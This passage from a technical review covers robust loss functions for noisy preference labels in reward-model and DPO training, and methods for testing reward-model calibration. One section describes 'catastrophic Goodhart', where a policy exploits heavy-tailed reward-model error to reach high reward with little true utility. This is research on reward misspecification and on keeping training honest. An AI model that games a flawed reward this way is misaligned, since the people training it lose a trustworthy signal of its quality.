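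A single distant value can pull a fitted normal curve away from the rest of the data because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. A curve centred on 0 gives the distant value an extremely small probability and therefore an enormous loss. Moving the curve reduces that loss by more than it adds for all the other data. The effect is even more extreme for a model that can predict only that people prefer A half the time or always. If one person in a million prefers B, minimizing the KL divergence leads to "half the time", because "always" gives an observed label zero probability and therefore an infinite loss.

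If contamination makes one value in 100,000 extreme, a sample of 1,000 ratings will usually contain no extreme values and have a mean near 0. With unlimited data, however, the fit can converge to a value arbitrarily far from 0. Park and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for the fit that minimises a more stable divergence.

One option is the density-power divergence. If q is the probability the model gives to the observed label, its loss is

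(sum of q^(1+γ) over all possible labels) − (1 + 1/γ)·q^γ.

As γ approaches 0, minimising this loss becomes equivalent to maximum likelihood. For larger γ, the gradient on each label is multiplied by q^γ, so labels to which the model assigns very low probability have little effect. For normal noise with γ = 1, the loss is equivalent to the −exp(−e²/2) loss in the ratings table.

For forced choices, this protection depends on sharing parameters between pairs. If one pair has unlimited labels and a gap that can be adjusted independently of other pairs, the density-power loss fits the observed 86.2% exactly, including the flipped labels. With only two possible answers, no label on that pair is far from the rest, so a label can be an outlier only if similar pairs favor the opposite answer.

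### Allowing for a known rate of flips

Several proposed losses include a flip rate ε. Label smoothing, which DPO users call conservative DPO (cDPO), is the soft-label loss for graded preferences with p = 1 − ε for every label.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the debiased loss from robust DPO, or rDPO:

[−(1 − ε)·log σ(d) + ε·log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

If labels really flip at rate ε, the average of this loss over the flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. The formula breaks down at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. A third approach puts the flips into the likelihood itself:

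−log[(1 − ε)·σ(d) + ε·σ(−d)].

The table compares how strongly each loss pulls on the gap at different values of d, with ε = 0.1. The last column shows the gap each loss fits to one pair when the true gap is 3 and 10% of the labels are flipped.

| Loss | d = 3 | d = 0 | d = −3 | d = −10 | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
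| Debiased | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 3.00 |
| Likelihood with flips | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

Label smoothing shrinks the reward gap further instead of undoing the shrinkage from flipped labels, though it keeps gaps finite when a vote is unanimous. The debiased loss recovers the true gap, but it has a larger gradient on every label, including the wrong ones. That gradient also never drops to zero, so a network that can fit each label separately will widen the gaps without limit. The likelihood with flips also recovers the true gap, and its gradient is close to zero on labels that strongly contradict the model's prediction.

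*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared such losses by training a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. The table shows the percentage of responses that a separate reward model preferred to those from a model trained with DPO on clean labels, counting each tie as half a win.

| Training | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
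|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing, true rate | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Debiased, true rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than making no correction, as the double shrinkage would suggest. It also helped little on ordinary data without added flips. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found that label smoothing won fewer than half its comparisons with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts for all three language models in their main comparison.

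PLC-DPO and RW-DPO adjust each pair separately. PLC-DPO uses the current reward gap to estimate the probabilities that the label is correct, that it is flipped and that the pair is a tie, then weights three losses by those probabilities. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. The weight stays at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

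Better detection of errors can explain only part of the success of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO. Both also beat DPO when no flipped labels were added, with scores of 53.8 for PLC-DPO and 52.8 for RW-DPO. PLC-DPO's correction was no better targeted than a random one, since the share that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate. RW-DPO targeted flipped pairs better, with 26% to 51% of its correction falling on them, but it flagged only about 30% of them, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct.

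Correcting for flipped labels when there are none also increases error. In a simulation with clean labels, the relative error of the fitted parameters was 0.16 for plain DPO, 0.31 for the likelihood that models flips, and 0.45 for the debiased loss.

Losses with a single flip rate can't correct errors that depend on the content. In the same simulations, linking the flips to an irrelevant feature raised the error in the direction of DPO's parameters from 0.38 to 0.59, and the debiased loss did no better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary from pair to pair, but the labels alone can't determine that probability. If response A gets 32% of the votes, perhaps 80% of people prefer it and many made a mistake, or perhaps 32% prefer it and nobody made a mistake. The developer needs outside information, such as pairs that experts have checked.

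### Hölder-DPO and the loss of sincere minorities

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, wanted a loss for DPO whose influence falls to zero as a label contradicts the model more strongly. Statisticians call this property redescending. They prove that DPO, IPO, label smoothing and the debiased loss lack it, and that their own Hölder-DPO has it. The name comes from a family of divergences defined by Kanamori and Fujisawa (2018), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, which includes the density-power divergence. If s = σ(d) is the probability the model gives to the observed label, the loss is

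−(1 + γ)·s^γ + γ·s^(1+γ).

Its pull on the gap is γ(1 + γ)·s^γ·(1 − s)², which vanishes as s approaches 0.

The value of γ also changes what the reward represents. If a share p of people prefer A, the average slope is zero at

gap = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2 − γ).

With γ = 1, the best gap is the log-odds, as in Bradley–Terry. With γ = 2, the default, no finite gap is best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap in A's favor grows, whether A has 51% of the votes or 99%. The density-power divergence itself would recover p for any γ. The published loss doesn't, because it replaces the sum over possible labels with an average over the observed ones, an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues list as a limitation.

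With γ = 2, the loss for a vote for A and the loss for a vote for B always add up to −1. Flipping labels at random therefore only rescales the average loss and adds a constant, so the minimum stays in the same place at any flip rate below one half. This probably explains much of the method's robustness, but the reward no longer reflects how large the majority was.

In one test, the team trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons and flipped up to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average score at every flip rate. At 40%, 93% of the labels Hölder-DPO flagged were real flips, although it estimated the flip rate at only 24%. The team also trained Ministral-8B, a larger language model, on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers after Hölder-DPO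 and 58.0% after DPO.

The film-review test suits the method well. An automatic classifier supplied the original labels, and the team removed pairs with nearly equal scores, so every label that contradicted the classifier was an error. Human datasets also contain disagreement. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the labels in the Anthropic HH dataset are contaminated, and GPT-4 judged every method they tried more favorably after they removed the flagged labels. But their formula would also give 25% if people sincerely split 75 to 25 on every pair and the model became certain of each majority preference.

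They acknowledge in an appendix that the method treats the majority opinion as the target and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text but potentially harmful where people form opinions or deliberate. In the Pell Grant example, a robust loss could discard the votes of the students who need the information, because those votes contradict the majority.

Even perfect knowledge of the majority's preferences wouldn't show which labels are wrong. Suppose choices follow Bradley–Terry and 10% of the labels are flipped. When the true rewards of the two responses differ by 1, 77% of the votes against the better response are sincere, and when they differ by 3, 31% still are. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip from one label per pair requires reward gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Asking the same person again is more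 informative, because people will usually repeat a sincere preference but not a slip.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward

A reward model can also be wrong by a large amount on a few responses, and policy training may then make those responses common. Developers rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t increases. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

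The proof raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c, and leaves everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)],

which goes to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. For example, suppose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy that earns more than 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15. A policy that earns more than 100,000 in 0.01% of cases gains just as much, with a divergence of only 0.002. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, both changes would raise the average by about 10 and have a divergence of about 10.

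The reward equals true utility plus error. If the utility is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the starting model can have an enormous reward but no more utility than that model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

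If utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises average utility without limit. This can fail if utility and error are not independent. Suppose utility is standard normal, and the error is large and random for responses with utility between −1 and 1 but zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher reward then mostly selects mediocre responses with large positive errors, and their average utility tends to zero.

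A bounded reward, such as a predicted rating from 1 to 9, rules out heavy tails, but it also hides real differences beyond the ends of the scale. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses from the new policy. In the 1/t³ example, it is 11.5 for the first policy and 16.1 for the second, so the more extreme policy now has the larger penalty. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

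To test this, Zhang and colleagues raised the absolute value of each reward to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the order of responses but makes the tails of the reward distribution heavier. With a KL penalty, the transformed reward generally kept rising during training, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two scores moved together more closely.

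Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except for Starling's on random tokens, which was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and raise the average reward by only 0.019 (the paper prints 0.026).

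These results are consistent with light tails, and Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But 16,000 samples provide little evidence about texts that appear once in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The measurements also concern the reward, whereas the theorem's conclusion about utility depends on the error. When rewards are light-tailed, errors usually are too, but they may still depend on utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why optimising a reward model too hard lowers the quality of responses even when its rewards are light-tailed.

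## Testing a trained reward model for a wrong likelihood

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the response people chose gets the higher reward. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged. When people disagree, even a perfect model scores below 100%. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a perfect model and one with reward gaps three times too large both score 70%.

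Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026) shows that a reward model's accuracy can fall only slightly when many of its training labels are swapped. Wu swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs. The average reward gap halved at 16% swaps for the smaller reward model, DeBERTa, and at 33% for the larger one, Gemma. But DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points to chance.

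Swapping just 10% of the labels changed which response DeBERTa preferred in 11% of test pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, and ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of them. Statistical tests detected the swaps, but only by comparing the models with others trained on the original labels. A developer without those comparison models can't tell whether a small gap comes from wrong labels or from real disagreement.

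*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as accuracy. A fuller check can proceed in this order:

| Test | Data needed | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted against observed choice rates | Fresh labels, several per pair | Gaps of the wrong size | Errors that the fresh labels share with the training labels |
| Log-odds around triples | Labels from different people on all three pairs | Preferences that Bradley–Terry can't represent | The cause of the failure |
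| Refitting with reweighted pairs | The training labels | Rewards that depend on the mix of pairs | Effects of pairs nobody compared |
| Held-out log-likelihood | Labels that every rival can predict | Which assumption predicts better | Faults that all the rivals share |
| Ordinary against sandwich standard errors | Annotator identifiers | Dependence between one person's labels | Many wrong formulas |

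Many datasets lack the labels needed to run all of these tests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets such as HelpSteer3 have only about three labels per item. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref at first included only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues later published the individual ones for *Diverging Preferences*. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash because most datasets had too few raters per item, but such labels test agreement with Gemini rather than with people. Jiang and colleagues' own dataset is a rare exception, with 25 people judging each of 500 pairs.

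### Compare predicted and observed choice rates

Suppose a reward model predicts, for a group of response pairs, that 90% of people will choose the response it scores higher, and 140 of 200 fresh labels agree with its ranking. The observed share is 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7·0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%, so chance can't explain the difference between 70% and the predicted 90%.

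The model's gap in log-odds is 2.20, which is 2.6 times the 0.85 that the labels support. If both responses start out equally probable, a policy trained with a KL penalty and β at 1 would favour the higher-scoring response by 9 to 1 instead of 2.3 to 1. The model's 70% accuracy on these labels would not reveal the error.

This standard error assumes independent labels. If 20 people each gave ten labels, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9·0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The standard error rises to 5.4 points, which is still small enough to rule out 90%. To calculate this larger standard error, the developer needs to know which annotator gave each label.

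The pattern of errors helps locate the fault. If every reward gap is too large by the same factor, dividing all rewards by that factor corrects the gaps. An error that changes with the size of the gap suggests a wrong link function or flipped labels, while an error confined to one topic suggests that the labellers for that topic behave differently. It is better to compare predicted and actual wins for pairs or groups of pairs than for single responses, because Bradley–Terry training makes each response's totals match even when the formula is wrong.

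One label per pair is enough to check a model's average prediction for a group of pairs, but it can miss errors that cancel out within the group. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of labels will favour the predicted winner in every pair, while the true share is 90% for half the pairs and 30% for the other half. The average is still correct, but a second independent label per pair would reveal the errors. Both labels would favour the predicted winner in 45% of pairs, compared with 36% if the true share were 60% for every pair.

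Zhang and colleagues found signs of poor calibration in Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large open reward model. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being chosen. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the average was still 76%. Part of the excess over 50% arises because the figure always refers to the response the model scored higher. Their own Bradley–Terry model averaged 79% and 66% when trained on combined labels, and 67% and 58% when trained on every label.

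Jiang and colleagues report that reward models' scores correlate less well with human ratings when responses have similar quality or people disagree. They describe this as poor calibration, but correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrower, even if a model's errors stay the same size. Their 25 labels per pair would allow a direct comparison between the share of people a model predicts will prefer a response and the share who did.

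A developer can also correct the probabilities after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) does this with histogram binning, which groups pairs by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the observed preference rate in its group. The corrected log-odds no longer have to add up across pairs, so there may be no reward function that produces them.

### Check whether log-odds add up across triples

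In the earlier three-response example, where all three majorities are 70%, the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.85 instead of zero. With 200 labels per pair, the sum has a standard error of 0.27, so the departure from zero is clear. With five labels, the standard error is about 1.7, which is larger than the sum itself. All five people also agree on a given pair 17% of the time, which makes that pair's estimated log-odds infinite.

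Pooling many triples avoids this problem. The log-odds around a loop cancel if and only if its two directions are equally likely, which is Kolmogorov's loop criterion. If the developer takes one label for each pair in the example, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" occurs with probability 0.7·0.7·0.3 = 14.7%, and the reverse loop with probability 6.3%. In 1,000 similar triples, about 147 would form loops one way and 63 the other. For 210 loops in total, Bradley–Terry predicts about 105 each way, with a standard deviation of about 7.

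The reward model can set the order of A, B and C in each triple, as long as it wasn't trained on that triple's labels. The three labels must come from different people, because a person with a consistent ranking never produces a loop.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, develop a test for items that each have their own score. The test estimates how far the choice probabilities are from the nearest Bradley–Terry model. It needs at least two labels per pair, because squaring the observed share of choices overestimates the squared probability on average, and correcting for this requires a second label. With n items and k labels for every pair, the smallest typical deviation the test can detect scales as 1/√(nk).

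To decide when a deviation is too large, Makur and Singh simulate labels from Bradley–Terry models and use the 95th percentile of the resulting deviations as the threshold. Alternatively, they repeatedly find and reverse a loop in the real data, which does not change the data's probability if Bradley–Terry holds. Neither method can test pairs that nobody compared.

Comparisons between responses with similar rewards provide little evidence of a wrong likelihood, because most plausible link functions are nearly linear over small reward gaps. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero. If 10% of labels flip at random, the sum is 0.14 when the true A–B and B–C gaps are both 1, and 1.49 when both are 3. With 200 labels per pair, these sums are 0.5 and 4 standard errors from zero.

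A weaker condition can distinguish a wrong link function from a problem that no link function could fix. If people share one reward per response and one noise curve of any shape, and majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then the share preferring A to C must be at least as high as either of the other two shares. The 70–70–70 example passes, so a different link function could fit it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied this test to language models' own preferences and, in every model and dataset, found more violations than chance would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) counted cycles in language models' choices between films and compared the counts with those in simulated Bradley–Terry data. Neither result shows how often people violate these conditions.

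None of these tests shows who disagrees with whom. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the mix of preferences in a varied population requires rankings of three or more responses.

### Refit with a different mix of pairs

The developer can imitate a different comparison distribution by weighting the loss on each training pair and refitting the reward model. One version might double the weight of pairs whose two responses came from the same language model, and another might double the weight of all other pairs. If Bradley–Terry is correct and the network can express the true rewards, the refitted models should agree apart from sampling error. Refitting with random weights of the same spread shows how much the models would differ by chance.

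The comparison should use a fixed set of new responses and check the ratios between their reward gaps as well as their order, because the order never changes in the three-response example. If the changes disappear with a larger network, the smaller one probably lacked capacity. If they persist, the formula is the more likely cause.

This test needs no repeated labels, but it can miss a problem. A network that already fits every training label may hardly respond to the weights. Refitting only the final layer, with some regularisation, takes less compute and avoids variation between training runs, but it tests only the features the network has already learned.

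### Compare rival models on held-out labels

Held-out log-likelihood depends on whether the predicted probabilities are correct, as well as the order, but the differences can be small. In the three-response example, the average loss for Bradley–Terry is only 0.008 higher than for the true probabilities. Because both are scored on the same labels, the developer can calculate the difference in loss for each label and average these differences. With about 950 held-out labels, the average would be two standard errors from zero.

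The models being compared must predict the same outcomes. An ordered logit that spreads its probability over seven grades will have a higher loss than a model that predicts only the winner, even if the ordered logit is the better model. The developer can add up the ordered logit's probabilities for the grades that favour each response, then compare the models on predicting the winner alone. Each model should also get its own scale factor, fitted on separate data, because reward scale can affect the likelihood just as it affects the size of the ordered logit's errors.

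Another useful test compares the reward model with a network that reads both responses and predicts the choice directly, without subtracting two rewards. If that network predicts held-out choices clearly better, requiring log-odds to add up across pairs may be reducing the reward model's accuracy, although the second network may just have trained better. The split between training and test data should keep all responses to a prompt on the same side, and a separate split by annotator shows whether the model also predicts new annotators' choices.

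A higher likelihood doesn't show what caused the labels. If 10% of both the training and held-out labels are wrong in the same way, the model with the highest likelihood predicts the wrong labels too.

### Compare ordinary and sandwich standard errors

A large difference between the two standard errors is evidence that the likelihood is wrong or that the labels aren't independent. The comparison is most useful after summing each annotator's gradients, because it then shows how much the ordinary formula overstates the amount of independent evidence.

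Agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the likelihood is right, since they also agree in the three-response example, where the likelihood is wrong. For a large network, developers can usually calculate the sandwich estimate only for the final layer, which ignores uncertainty in the features. The calculation also fails if the best-fitting weights are infinite.

### Scores that don't require Bradley–Terry to be true

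Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define the score they want before choosing a model of the labels. One of their scores is a projection. For each prompt, it finds the scores s that minimise

Σ (log-odds of i over j − (s(i) − s(j)))², summed over pairs,

and then averages them over prompts. If Bradley–Terry holds, these are the usual rewards. Otherwise they are still the closest set of scores by this measure. In the three-response example, the gaps are 0.56, 0.56 and 1.13, however often labellers see each pair, as long as they see all three.

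To estimate a score, Frauen and colleagues train any suitable classifier to predict people's choices and then correct its errors using the labels. For each label, the correction is

(label − predicted probability) · (effect of that probability on the score) / (chance that the pair was labelled).

Suppose the score is A's win rate against B. The classifier predicts 90% for every prompt, the true rate is 70%, and people label a random half of the prompts. The average correction is ½·(0.7 − 0.9)/0.5 = −0.2, which lowers the estimate from 90% to the true 70%. The team trains the classifier on one part of the data and corrects it on another so that overfitting doesn't distort the result.

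For scores based on log-odds, the correction works well only if the predictions are already close. Suppose the true probability is 70%, which is log-odds of 0.85. The correction turns a prediction of 75% into log-odds of 0.83, but it overshoots from a prediction of 90% to −0.02. The confidence intervals are therefore valid in large samples, provided the classifier improves fast enough as the sample grows.

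In simulations with 1,000 prompts, nominal 95% intervals for the projection contained the true scores in 90% of runs, compared with 9% without the correction. With 2,000 prompts, the figures were 85% and 7%. The projection had larger errors than an estimator that assumed the Bradley–Terry model when that model was true, and smaller errors when it was false.

The method also requires every pair to have some chance of being labelled, and that chance can't depend on unrecorded factors that affect preferences. It is designed for items that appear across many prompts, such as chatbots, but most individual responses appear only once. To audit a reward model, a developer could therefore group responses by the language model that wrote them and compare the projected scores with the average rewards.

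The choice of score still matters. Frauen and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots on almost 33,000 Arena prompts using the projection, Borda score and a third method, and the rankings differed in places.

### Which errors matter for which use

Best-of-N sampling depends only on which response the reward model ranks first for each prompt, so errors in the size of the gaps between scores, or in the order of poor responses, do no harm. Suppose that for each prompt, a reward model orders 64 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 63 of the 2,016 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 97%, but best-of-64 always picks the worst response.

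Wu tested this use by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selecting among them with a reward model, and scoring the selected responses with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Selection raised that score by 0.335 when the selecting model was also trained on unaltered labels, but hardly changed it when half of the selecting model's training labels were swapped. Theَ scores that this corrupted model gave its own selections still kept rising as it chose from more responses. Checking the model's accuracy would have revealed the problem in this extreme case, since accuracy had already fallen to chance.

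Training with a KL penalty also depends on the relative sizes of the reward gaps, so if only the gaps on coding prompts are too large, no single β will suit all prompts. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) similarly argues that the scores of models that predict events can reflect how often an outcome wins comparisons instead of how often it occurs. The Borda theorem guarantees only the order of the scores.

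Developers can estimate the effect of such errors before training a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, sampled 8,192 responses per prompt and weighted each by the exponential of its reward divided by β, as in the formula for the best policy. They then averaged a stronger model's rewards using these weights. The method can't represent a policy far from the starting model, because the divergence from equal weights on 8,192 samples can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0.

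Averaging rewards across prompts requires comparable scales. The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels out of the difference between two chatbots' averages only if both answer the same prompts. Whether or not the prompts match, the comparison can be wrong if reward gaps are stretched or shrunk more on some prompts than on others. Suppose chatbot X leads chatbot Y by 1 on each of ten writing prompts and trails by 1.5 on each of ten coding prompts. Y is better on average, but if noisier labels halve the coding gaps, X appears better.

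*CHARM: Calibrating Reward Models With Chatbot Arena Scores* (2025) checks for a related bias by comparing the win rates implied by a model's rewards with the win rates from Chatbot Arena, which can show that the reward model overrates a particular chatbot. During policy training with GRPO, a constant added to every reward for a prompt also cancels, because GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward.

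Few studies train policies on separate reward models that differ only in their loss. Most comparisons of losses measure only accuracy or best-of-N performance, or use DPO, where changing the loss directly changes the policy's training. Zhang and colleagues, whose joint model combines Bradley–Terry with regression on ratings, trained policies with reinforcement learning. With the smaller datasets, the policy trained on the joint model's reward won 75.7% of comparisons against one trained on a single-objective reward model and lost 23.8%. With the larger datasets, it won 71.3% and lost 28.0%. As in their other tests, some of the improvement may come from the joint model's extra training data.
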